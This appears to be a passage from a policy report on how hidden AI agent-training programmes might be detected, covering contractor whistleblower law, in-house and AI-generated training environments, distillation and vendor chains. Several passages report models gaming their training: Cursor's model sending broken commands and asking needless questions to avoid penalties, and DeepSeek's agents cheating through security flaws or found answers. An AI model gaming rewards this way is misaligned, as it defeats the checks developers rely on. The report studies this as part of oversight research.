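Confidentiality agreements are the most obvious obstacle. Contractors who learn who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them say little more than that they provide expertise in some field to improve a top AI lab's models.

Workers also fear losing their income. Most of the people in Dzieza's article asked for a pseudonym. Vendors stop and restart projects so often that a contractor who lost work after speaking to a regulator would struggle to prove that this was the reason. Poverty adds to this fear. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing firm in Argentina, and found that economic dependence made workers obedient to instructions.

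Vendors also monitor people while they work. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, according to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026). One worker told Dzieza that the software monitored everything he did on his computer. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about tracking and identity checks on Outlier, a platform that Scale runs. Scale says it discloses these practices and that contributors agree to them, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026).

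This monitoring probably discourages people from keeping copies of instructions or tasks. But it also creates records of who worked on which project and for how long, and a regulator with legal powers could demand those records from the vendor.

Vendors can also make it harder for workers to share information with each other. Mercor ended the Instagram project and offered the same job under a new name, Nova, for $16 an hour instead of $21. In the new workspace, workers could no longer message one another directly, and most of the chat channels were gone.

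Pay cuts like this give contractors a reason to talk, and perhaps to exaggerate. Workers are suing Scale and Surge in California over unpaid wages. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that others have lost work on OpenAI projects because they used AI to do it. An investigator shouldn't dismiss these people, since someone with a grudge over pay doesn't obviously gain by inventing the client's name or the type of task. Their accounts would still need support from documents or from colleagues without the same grievance.

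Paying for information creates a different bias. Two US financial regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and Beri and Baker recommend something similar for AI. Because these rewards depend on a successful case, a made-up story should earn nothing. But people would also lose nothing by guessing, so the scheme would probably attract many weak tips. A journalist or rival vendor who paid in advance would take a bigger risk, since the contractor could keep the money even if the story was false.

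### Whom the law protects in late 2026

| Law | Independent contractors | Subcontracted workers | People abroad | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only employees with a contract under California law | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Still a bill |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes | Only with a contract under EU law | Has covered the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026 |

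SB 53 is California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. Early drafts protected contractors, but legislators narrowed the wording in the first week of September 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final law forbids developers to make contracts that stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, but it does not cover the agreements that contractors sign with data vendors.

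LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are employees. Workers suing Scale and Surge also say that the companies wrongly classified them as contractors. If they won, they might be covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in any industry who report violations of the law. But the maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, although a worker could also sue for damages.

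The federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would do much more. As introduced in the US Congress, it would cover current and former contractors, count subcontractors as employers and prevent anyone from signing these rights away. A contractor who suffered retaliation could recover double the lost pay. But the bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

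The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects self-employed people and anyone working for a contractor, subcontractor or supplier when they report reasonable suspicions about their own organisation or another one they were in contact with through work. It is less clear whether workers who are not told a client's name count as having been "in contact" with that client.

A company that punishes a whistleblower has to show that it had another reason, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch. That would help contractors whose projects tend to end without explanation.

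A freelancer in Nairobi with an American contract would have no such protection, but could still report anonymously to the EU's AI Office. The office's online tool accepts reports from anyone with a professional connection to a model provider, including contractors and suppliers, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

All three laws protect people who report a breach of some rule or, in the American cases, a serious danger. None of them makes undeclared agent training an offence, so a contractor who reported it today would probably have no protection unless the report also involved one of these. If Congress passed both the whistleblower bill and a ban on agents, people who reported breaches of the ban would be protected, because the bill applies to any violation of federal law in AI development. To give the same protection, the EU would have to put a new rule into the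 AI Act or add it to the directive's list.

### Should the law cover contractors?

Contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to the San Francisco Public Press. American whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect contractors, and an expert report that California's governor commissioned in 2024 recommended the same for AI. The argument for protecting them is even stronger in agent training, because they write so many of the tasks. A law covering only developers' employees would leave out most of the people who see those tasks.

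AI developers object that wider protection would expose their trade secrets. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that protecting too many people would also lead more people to misuse the law. Data vendors have a similar interest in secrecy because they promise their clients confidentiality. Meta left Mercor after the 2026 breach.

Another objection is that a contractor who gave an investigator a sample of tasks might be handing over users' private conversations. According to Fortune, Meta says that contractors on some projects may see users' personal information and that sharing it without permission breaks the company's rules.

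The trade-secret objection is weaker when reports go only to officials. The federal bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors, but not to journalists. American trade-secret law already gives individuals immunity if they disclose a secret to the government in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation. That immunity doesn't stop a vendor from ending their contracts, but the bill would make it illegal to do so in retaliation.

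The number of mistaken reports could be a bigger problem. About 30,000 people work on Mercor's platform each week. If 1% of them reported a suspicion in a year, the regulator would receive 300 tips about this one vendor, mostly from people unsure who the client was. The regulator could record the codename, dates and type of work from each tip, and investigate when tips from different sources began to match.

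## How easily can a developer build the environments itself?

Every leading developer already makes some of its own environments, and a small team of good engineers can build them for coding tasks. Environments for office work take more people, because someone has to recruit experts in each profession and check what they write. A developer that does all this itself leaves no invoices with data vendors, but it needs its own staff, who know which developer they work for.

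### What developers already make themselves

One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", as developers built up their own data teams. Working in-house lets developers avoid the vendor's margin and keep their training priorities confidential. They also know some subjects, such as AI research, better than a vendor would. Since developers have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, a decision to stop buying is weak evidence of undeclared training.

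Most developers still both build environments and buy them. The investor Jennifer Li, quoted in Inside Telecom's *RL Environments Ambition the Rise of Agentic AI Companies*, says all the big labs build environments in-house but also look to vendors because the work is so complex. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building an in-house team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Slides, so it doesn't need to pay anyone to imitate them. In China, Z.ai has built more than 10,000 coding environments from real bug reports and their fixes, according to *GLM-5* (2026).

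xAI has hired "AI tutors" directly since it launched. They were its largest team in September 2025, when it dismissed at least 500 generalists and began hiring specialists instead, according to Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*. By June 2026 it had reportedly paused that hiring too (Bhowmik (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’*, covers the pause).

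Developers could also buy an environment company outright, but clear examples are scarce. Mercor bought Deeptune, but Mercor is itself a vendor. Mergers & Acquisitions' *OpenAI Acquire Ona to Expand Codex Platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI bought Ona, which gave it cloud workspaces where agents can keep working over long periods. These workspaces are a related product, but they are not a set of training tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code, which they can turn into coding tasks.

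Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gets training material from its own customers. When a user keeps an edit or complains about it, Cursor turns that reaction into a reward. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account, the company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these interactions and can release an updated model every five hours. Cursor also trains in simulated environments. Its Composer 2.5 model, which started from the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

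So a company much smaller than OpenAI can get close to the top in one field. But Cursor's method depends on many people using an agent every day, which would make the agent's existence hard to hide.

### Why developers still pay vendors

Managing experts is harder than finding them. xAI's job advertisement *Onboarding & Training Specialist*, for example, seeks someone to get new tutors started, track their progress, look for gaps in their skills and help plan how many tutors each programme needs. A developer that stops using vendors has to do much of this work itself.

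Checking quality also takes a lot of engineering. Reflection AI, an American developer, describes its checks in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). For command-line tasks, the reference solution must score 1 in all five trials, and a script that does nothing must score 0 in all five. A model then looks for more than 15 kinds of problem, such as a grader that ignores part of the instructions, and human experts check how reliable the model's judgements are. Reflection also discards any task that a strong model can't solve in a set number of attempts.

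The last check is for cheating. Reflection gives an agent a list of known tricks and has it try to earn full marks with a wrong or incomplete solution. If the agent succeeds, Reflection throws the task out.

Some cheating appears only after training begins. Cursor's model learned to send broken commands to avoid penalties, and to ask unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. Cursor noticed one such problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

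A large lab can overcome all these difficulties, and probably keeps buying environments because it is faster. A small lab can handle the graders if it sticks to code, where existing tests do much of the grading. It would struggle to supervise lawyers, accountants and doctors at the same time. It might also produce poor simulations. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to hastily make buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

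Ordinary companies can carry out narrow projects. Prime Intellect, which rents out computing and training tools, says it has more than 6,000 customers. One of them, the finance company Ramp, trained a small agent that beat Anthropic's Claude Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets.

A state programme could assign experts from ministries, the armed forces or state-owned companies, so it wouldn't need to advertise for them. It would probably be short of engineers who know how models exploit graders, since most of them work for AI companies. A state that could bring in a leading AI company's team would have few difficulties left. These are guesses, because a secret programme wouldn't publish its methods.

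### What anyone can download

A developer can start from environments that others have shared. By February 2026, Prime Intellect's Environments Hub had more than 1,000 environments from over 250 creators, with more than 100,000 downloads, according to the company's *Introducing Lab* (2026). In October 2025, the company had counted about 400 environments, including tests (*Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program*, 2025). Meta and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, run a similar project called OpenEnv, which gives environments a common format.

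The public supply of coding tasks is even larger. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) provides 32,079 ready-to-run tasks in 20 programming languages, and more than 120,000 others that need some setup. *daVinci-Env* (2026) adds 45,320 Python environments. Each collection is larger than the 24,667 GitHub tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2. At the lowest usual vendor price of $200 a task, the two ready-to-run sets together would cost about $15 million.

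In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested how much open data can improve a model's performance on agent tasks. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of agent work. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Its average over seven agent tests rose from 22.8% to 44.8%.

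*Tmax* (2026) reports 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with a model of only 9 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on tasks that are now public.

These models are useful agents but well behind the best models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached about 81% on SWE-bench Verified in November 2025. Some of that gap must come from the open models' size and age rather than their training data, so a larger model trained on the same tasks would presumably do better. Prime Intellect has trained *INTELLECT-3.1*, a model about three times the size of Qwen3-32B, in environments that are all on its Hub.

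Choosing among free tasks also takes skill. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks, and models trained on them scored from 0% to 32% on a sample of SWE-bench Verified. But they published their results, so other developers can skip most of that work.

Reflection's Beam is a good indication of where the free supply of tasks runs out. Reflection drew on seven public collections for software engineering and used public tasks for maths and web search. It rejected the public command-line tasks it looked at because they weren't good enough. For professional work such as reports and spreadsheets, it used only tasks from vendors and tasks generated by its own software. It also bought coding, command-line, maths and search tasks from vendors, although it could make them itself.

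A hidden programme limited to coding could therefore do without buying environments or task data, but one aimed at general office work would have to make far more of its own.

### A budget for 2,000 tasks

Mercor substantially improved Alibaba's Qwen model with about 2,000 tasks. To estimate the cost of making that many in-house, we use wages from xAI's job advertisements. xAI's *AI Tutor* (2026) offers software engineers $60 to $100 an hour, and xAI's *Tutor* (2026) offers mathematicians $45 to $75. The Verge reported that writing one set of grading criteria often takes ten hours or more, so we allow ten hours for each task and its grader. We assume the time for checking and the cost of managers.

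| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks and graders | 10 hours each at $80 an hour | $1.6 million |
| Checking by a second expert | 3 hours each at $80 an hour | $0.5 million |
| Simple copies of five programs | $20,000 each, the vendor price | $0.1 million |
| Managers and engineers | 4 people for six months at $200,000 a year | $0.4 million |
| Total | | $2.6 million |

That is about $1,300 a task, in the upper half of the $200 to $2,000 that vendors usually charge. If a third of the tasks failed their checks and the experts had to write replacements, the total would be about $3.6 million.

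Vendor prices give a rough check on the budget's 13 hours per task. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, a $2,000 task would pay for about 17 hours of an expert's time at $80 an hour, and a $200 task for less than two. Thirteen hours would therefore suit a demanding task, while simpler tasks would cost much less, whether the developer bought them or built them itself.

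Doing the work in-house doesn't save much at this scale. If a vendor charged $2.6 million and kept a third, the developer would avoid paying that share of almost $0.9 million, but would have to spend perhaps half of it on its own managers. A saving at that rate matters to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year. For a small hidden programme, keeping outsiders from knowing about it would be a much better reason to work in-house.

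Training on the tasks could cost more than making them. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a vendor, of around $2,400 in computing per task, or $4.8 million for 2,000 tasks. Foody gives a figure of $500,000 for a run on 1,800 tasks, or about $280 per task. Differences in model size and the number of attempts could explain much of the gap.

### What in-house work leaves visible

The budget implies 26,000 hours of expert work, enough to occupy 54 people full-time for twelve weeks. If each of them independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report would be 42%. A secret programme would choose its people carefully, so the real chance could be much lower. But these people could identify the developer with certainty, unlike most of a vendor's contractors.

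Meta's programme to record its own staff at work became public almost at once. In April 2026 the company told employees in the United States that a new tool, the Model Capability Initiative, would capture their clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train AI agents. Reuters had seen the memo announcing it within the week, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. Meta later paused the programme after an internal leak.

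More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's recording of workers' keystrokes. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*).

Meta had announced the programme to thousands of people and wasn't trying to hide its purpose, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly a secret programme would become public. It does suggest that a developer can't record a large workforce without the public hearing about it.

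Other traces are easier to explain away:

| Trace | Who might see it | Innocent explanations | How specific it is to agent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, doctors or accountants on the payroll | Auditors, tax officials | Chatbot training, testing, ordinary office work | Low |
| Job advertisements | Anyone | Testing, or agents that the developer has declared | Moderate if they mention environments |
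| Software licences | Software companies | Ordinary office work | Very low |
| Copies of commercial products | Staff, inspectors, sometimes the product's owner | Testing agents, developing a rival product | Moderate |
| Many simulated computers running beside AI chips | Cloud providers, inspectors | Software testing, benchmarks, running finished agents | Moderate, or high if the model is also being updated |

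Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found clues to six companies' chips, data centres and products, but warns that a company may already have a team in an area where it isn't advertising jobs. A lack of such advertisements therefore doesn't show that a developer isn't building environments itself.

A developer that copies a commercial product by collecting pages from the live service can alert the product's owner. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened its limits on automated collection from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to imitate. The owner would see unusual traffic but couldn't easily tell an agent developer from anyone else collecting pages.

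Computing is the most promising trace because a developer can't train without it. Each attempt at a coding task needs a convincing simulated computer with its own files and programs. A Cursor researcher says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes tell when an environment is fake. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes spreading about 13,000 stored copies of such computers across several machines with ordinary processors.

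At the top end, Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and ran more than 100 million attempts. Even at 5% of the chips' rated speed, that would be around 3 × 10^24 operations, above the draft treaty's limit of 10^24. Inspectors already monitoring chips would have a good chance of noticing a run that size, but they could much more easily miss a $500,000 run like the one Foody describes.

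An inspector with access to the machines could also see whether the training chips keep sending updated weights to the chips that run the attempts, as they do in reinforcement learning. Running a benchmark or serving customers with a finished agent doesn't require this. If the updated model was also working inside thousands of simulated computers, there would be few explanations other than agent training. Supervised fine-tuning would not show this pattern, so a run like Raoof and colleagues' would look much like any other fine-tuning unless the inspector could read the data.

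## Do AI-generated tasks remove the need for vendors?

A hidden programme that didn't need the best possible agent could probably manage without a vendor, because it could have an AI model write its training tasks. In one test, each usable task cost about $12, compared with the $200 to $2,000 vendors usually charge. Generated tasks are good enough to turn a mediocre model into a capable office agent. Human-made material still trains better models in some comparisons, and the leading developers keep paying for it.

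### How a model makes a task

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes the process using trip planning as an example. An agent starts with only that task category and a computer with a command line and a search tool. It collects data on hotels, restaurants and attractions from the internet and stores it in a database. Then it writes the simulated software, a set of small functions such as one that lists every hotel in a city. The model being trained can access the data only through these functions.

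Next, the agent writes a simple task, a program that solves it and a grader that checks the solution. If the grader rejects the solution, the agent rewrites the program or the grader until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder in stages, adding functions where it needs them. In the example, the finished task is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated hotels or restaurants and a second-day budget that depends on the price of that night's hotel.

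Finally, DeepSeek had the model it was training attempt the tasks and threw out any that the model failed 100 times in a row. That left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

A model can write tasks that it mostly can't solve, because checking an itinerary is much easier than finding one. On a random sample of 50 tasks, the DeepSeek model that wrote them solved 12% in a single try, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

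Moonshot relied more on simulation for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools and used models to generate over 20,000 more. One model played the user, a simulator imitated the tools' responses, and a judge model kept only the attempts that met written criteria. Moonshot used these attempts for supervised fine-tuning but still ran real software for coding tasks.

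Newer methods need little starting material to generate environments. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a fully automatic system that turns just a phrase, such as "flight booking", into a working environment with checked tasks. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares four methods of generating command-line environments from existing examples. Each method produced 100 verified environments using fewer than 3 million model tokens, an average of under 30,000 per environment.

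DeepSeek now trains its model to write better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that are both difficult and correct. For coding, one agent designs the task, another builds it, and several others try to solve it. An inspector then looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model as far from perfect at creating tasks, but attributes essentially all the gains from post-training to improvements in the generated data and environments.

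The $12 figure comes from *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write training data. It is the cost per usable task for Moonshot's Kimi-K3, including the cost of tasks that failed. Each usable task also took about four hours of running time. At that price, 2,000 tasks would cost $24,000, about a hundredth of the $2.6 million estimated earlier for making them with in-house experts. A hundred copies of the agent running in parallel would finish them in about three and a half days.

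### What models learn from generated tasks

DeepSeek tested its generated tasks by using reinforcement learning to train a model on them alone. The model improved substantially on three outside tests of tool use, in environments it hadn't trained in. Training only on coding and search didn't improve scores on those tests.

These fully generated tasks were about 5% of the 85,000 that DeepSeek used for V3.2's agent training. Another 59% were generated questions that the model answered with a real search engine, and the rest were coding and data problems taken from the internet. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) concludes from the reports on five Chinese model families, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, that synthetic data is the core of their agent training. For DeepSeek, that is true only if the search questions count as synthetic. Either way, DeepSeek did not need to order any of these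 tasks from a data vendor.

*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on office work. The team generated 112,686 tasks in 612 occupations, using a mix of real and invented files. A strong model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, attempted each task, and smaller models learned to imitate its work.

One of these students was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Its rating on a version of OpenAI's GDPval test rose from 879 to 1565, close to the 1588 of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 686 points means the judge should prefer the trained model's work to the untrained model's about 98% of the time.

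The judge was an AI model, and might have given the student higher scores for the format it copied from GLM-5.3. But the student also improved on three other tests of professional work, and its score more than doubled on two of them.

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the first 5,000 tasks. Buying that many from a vendor would cost $1 million to $10 million.

University groups can do this too. A group at Ohio State University used fully synthetic tasks to train agents that search the web and write research reports (*QUEST*, 2026). Its largest model approached or beat closed commercial agents on eight tests.

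### Comparisons with human-made material

Few studies directly compare generated tasks with human-made ones. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to answer questions by searching. They trained one version of each model on 55,000 questions about Wikipedia content from human-made collections, and the other on 55,000 questions about imaginary people, such as "Who is the sister of a friend of Alice's parent?" A program generated the second set from fixed rules, without an AI model.

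Training on the human-made questions gave better results on tests built from the same 2018 edition of Wikipedia. On newer tests, their advantage shrank for all four models and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Kabra and colleagues think a model trained on real articles can rely on facts it has memorised, while a model trained in an imaginary world has to learn to search. The result may not apply to work such as accounting, which requires knowing facts about the field.

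*From History to State* (2026) includes a comparison that favours people more clearly. It concerns a mock web shop and the code that tracks a model's progress there and awards points. People wrote one version, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the other. The figures are the percentage of 500 shopping goals that a small Qwen model met:

| Who wrote the tracking and scoring code | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
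|---|---|---|
| People | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.2% | 65.8% |

Reinforcement learning added 14.6 points with the human version and 4.6 with the generated one. A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good examples, doesn't use the scoring rules, so mistakes in the rules matter only in reinforcement learning, when the model trains to maximise its score. The result comes from one experiment in one shop, but it suggests that generated material is a better substitute for human work in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning.

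Generated tasks can also be correct but uncreative. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), three expert reviewers rated about 98% of 47 generated tasks correct but only 38% creative.

### Where generated tasks fail

Zeng and colleagues counted faults in three sets of 5,000 tasks. For the first set, a model planned which files each task needed. For the second, it also planned where each fact would appear and what the solver would need to work out from it. For the third, another model attempted each task and reported problems, which a repair model then fixed.

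| Share of tasks with the fault | Plan of files | Plan of facts | Plan of facts, plus repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files contradict each other | 33% | 26% | 5% |
| The material doesn't support the answer | 25% | 7% | 3% |
| The solver can't carry out the task | 11% | 7% | 0.5% |
| The material gives the answer away | 1.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| **Rating of a model trained on the set** | 1245 | 1293 | 1326 |

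The same model started at 879, so even the set with the most errors produced about four-fifths as much improvement as the repaired set. This makes an investigator's job harder, because a hidden programme could get useful results from careless work. However, the student learned by imitation, and bad tasks do less harm in that kind of training. An AI model also counted the faults, and it may have missed some that an accountant or lawyer would notice.

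In reinforcement learning, the model being trained looks for weaknesses itself. DeepSeek's agents frequently tried to cheat, and some exploited recently disclosed security flaws or found answers on the servers that supply software packages.

Kabra and colleagues encountered a subtler version of the problem when they added more conditions to their questions. The models learned to search for one rare detail that led straight to the right article, and stopped breaking questions into steps. As a result, the models did worse on real questions.

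Limited variety seems easier to overcome. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports that variety among its 1,000 generated environments held steady as the collection grew. Adding more tasks of the same kind eventually helps less, though. In Zeng and colleagues' study, increasing the number of tasks from 75,000 to 110,000 added only 13 rating points. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found diminishing returns with just 2,322 successful attempts from six web environments, and suggests that a wider range of environments might help more than further attempts. A developer can generate a wider range by having a model work through a list of occupations.

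Tasks on which experts disagree, such as choosing a legal strategy, are harder to generate because no short program can grade them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes thousands of generated environments for professional work. Code checks facts, such as values in a database, and several AI judges score the rest. When the judges disagree, the developer treats the scoring criterion as possibly ambiguous.

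Agreement between the judges is weaker evidence that they are right if they learned the same mistakes from the same texts. If three judges were each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority verdict would be wrong about 10% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, it would be wrong 20% of the time.

Some developers therefore involve people at the start. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes semiconductor tasks based on real work scenarios that experts had reviewed. For *Fara-1.5* (2026), the developers recorded people using software and gave the task-writing model a few human-written examples, then generated six environments, including email and a calendar. DeepSeek builds tasks from the work sessions of its own employees and outside partners. These methods require far fewer people than writing every task by hand. A secret programme could use its own staff, though each would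 be a potential witness.

DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails the largest models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. The gap is consistent with generated tasks being weakest in specialist fields, but it could also be due to the model's size, since DeepSeek designed it to be small and cheap to run.

### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the output of another, usually more capable, model. For an agent, that output is a set of trajectories. The developer needs tasks for the other model to attempt, but a model can generate these too, as in Zeng and colleagues' study.

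The choice of teacher made a large difference there. The student reached a rating of 1483 when trained on GLM-5.3's attempts at 30,000 of the tasks, but only 1248 when DeepSeek's weaker V4-Flash was the teacher on the same tasks. A developer that wants to train a very good agent this way therefore has a strong reason to copy the best model it can access, which may belong to a rival.

In 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek of distilling its Claude models on a mass scale. OpenAI raised similar concerns, including in a letter to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Kannegieter reports both as allegations and includes no response from the accused companies. The accusers compete with those companies and hold the main evidence, so outsiders would have trouble checking the claims.

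A later report gives some idea of how much a developer can depend on a rival's model. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the release was delayed partly because American companies' safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. This explanation comes from one unnamed person, and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the newspaper. The company still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, so the safeguards can't have stopped its work altogether.

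If a developer copies a model that it can use only through a provider's service, the provider's logs are better evidence of the training than any vendor's accounts. GLM-5.3 took an average of 57 turns on each of Zeng and colleagues' tasks. A provider whose model did the same work would have a record of about 6.5 million turns, with dates, instructions and the results of each action. This record would be nearly a complete copy of the training data, while a vendor's invoice might give only a price and a project name.

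The provider would still have to pick out this customer from many others who run agents all day. A company that automates its accounting probably sends much the same jobs every week, about real suppliers. Someone collecting training data might send tasks from hundreds of occupations, set at fictional companies, but so might someone running a large benchmark. The account may also be in another company's name. And a rule that made providers search their logs would expose the private business of many innocent customers.

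Provider logs don't help when a developer can download the teacher model. DeepSeek has published the weights of V4.1-Flash, which scores 1600 on the same office test, only 46 points below GLM-5.3. A developer could run it on its own computers and collect as many trajectories as it liked without any provider seeing them. Zeng and colleagues didn't try V4.1-Flash as a teacher, but they did try V4-Flash, which also has public weights, and it still raised their student's rating by 369 points. So provider logs are likely to catch only developers that want to copy the best closed models.

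### Why leading developers still pay experts

Mercor's revenue was 70% higher in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If AI-generated tasks were as good as human-made ones, its revenue should be falling.

Mercor itself uses a lot of AI. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that the company says it spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on salaries. "Salaries" probably refers to Mercor's own employees and not to its contractors, who receive about two-thirds of its revenue. If that share still holds, most of the money still goes to people, and unless Mercor is losing money, it spends less than half as much on inference as on contractors.

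Computing costs help explain why the leaders pay for human-made tasks. Barber and Denain cite $2,400 in computing per task, so the total is $3,400 with a $1,000 human-made task and $2,412 with a $12 generated one. The human-made task is worth buying if the model learns at least 41% more from it. The web-shop experiment suggests that a difference of this size is possible, since reinforcement learning added three times as many points with the human-written code.

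In a small training run like Foody's, however, computing costs about $280 per task. The total would then be $1,280 for a human-made task and $292 for an AI-generated one, so the human-made task would have to improve the model more than four times as much to be worth its price.

Leading developers also have no stronger model to copy, and they need tasks at the edge of what any model can do. A developer that is a year behind can use a better model as a teacher. Vendor revenue is therefore good evidence that experts help make the best models, but poor evidence that a hidden programme would need experts. But a hidden programme trying to overtake the leaders would have the same reasons to hire them.

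A purchase can remain just as suspicious as generated tasks spread, because innocent developers can stop buying too. In the earlier invented example, investigators found orders from 60% of developers with hidden programmes and 20% of innocent developers, and 5% of all developers had a hidden programme. If both order rates fell by half, finding an order would still raise the probability of a hidden programme from 5% to 14%, but finding no order would lower it only to 3.9%, instead of 2.6%.

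Hidden programmes have an extra reason to stop buying, so the share of them that buy would probably fall further. If investigators found orders at only 15% of hidden programmes and 10% of innocent developers, finding an order would raise the probability that a developer has a hidden programme to about 7%. Finding none would lower it only slightly, to 4.7%.

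## How do subcontractors and offshore firms hide the end client?

A developer that buys human-made training material usually has at least one company, and sometimes three or more, between it and the people who write the material. Each company knows who pays it and whom it pays, but often little else. An investigator who starts with a worker may have to trace the work through every one of these companies to identify the end client, the developer that trains a model on the material.

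### From the developer down to the worker

A long chain can have five links, though most orders probably skip one or two of them.

| Link | Example | What it usually knows about the links above it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, Google | It is the end client |
| Main vendor | Scale AI, Surge AI | The client's name and what it ordered, but not always how it will use the material |
| Staffing platform | Mercor in early 2024 | The vendor's name and the general kind of client |
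| Local outsourcing firm | Companies in Datong or Baoding, in northern China | The company that pays it |
| Worker | Katya, in Dzieza's article | The platform's name and the project's codename |

In early 2024, Scale AI asked Mercor, then a young staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*. OpenAI, Anthropic and others were teaching their chatbots to code, and Scale needed engineers to produce the training data. A developer's accounts would have shown payments to Scale, and Mercor's would have shown payments from Scale, so only Scale had the records to connect the developer with the engineers.

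Mercor knew that the end customers were AI labs. Its chief executive later told Felicis, one of its investors, that working through a company with direct access to the labs had seemed more efficient. When the engineers complained about missed pay, Mercor stopped working through Scale and began selling to AI companies itself. Handshake also entered the market after established vendors came to it looking for experts. Companies in the middle of a chain have a strong commercial reason to find out who the client is, so some of them probably know more than is in their contracts.

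The chain can also include a separate recruiter that finds the workers. According to Dzieza's article, Katya, the Mercor contractor who wrote chatbot prompts, first saw an ad from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles. The ad offered copywriting work starting at $45 an hour and sent her to Mercor's website.

Some vendors also recruit under other names, as Scale does with Remotasks and Outlier. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) gives customer confidentiality as the reason for keeping Remotasks separate, and Outlier doesn't name its clients. Surge AI appeared to own three work platforms (Data Annotation, Task Up and Get Hybrid), according to Wikipedia, and critics complained that Data Annotation wasn't open about its ownership. These brands hide the vendor from workers much better than from investigators, who can look up a company's owners.

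Even a vendor's managers may not know what a project is for. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) reports that Appen held at least $17 million in American military contracts between 2005 and 2020. Nine former managers said Appen closely guarded the details of this work. One, who managed teams of Somali speakers, understood the technical aims but didn't always know why the client wanted the data. The workers couldn't see their project manager's real name.

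### An order worth 5 million yuan

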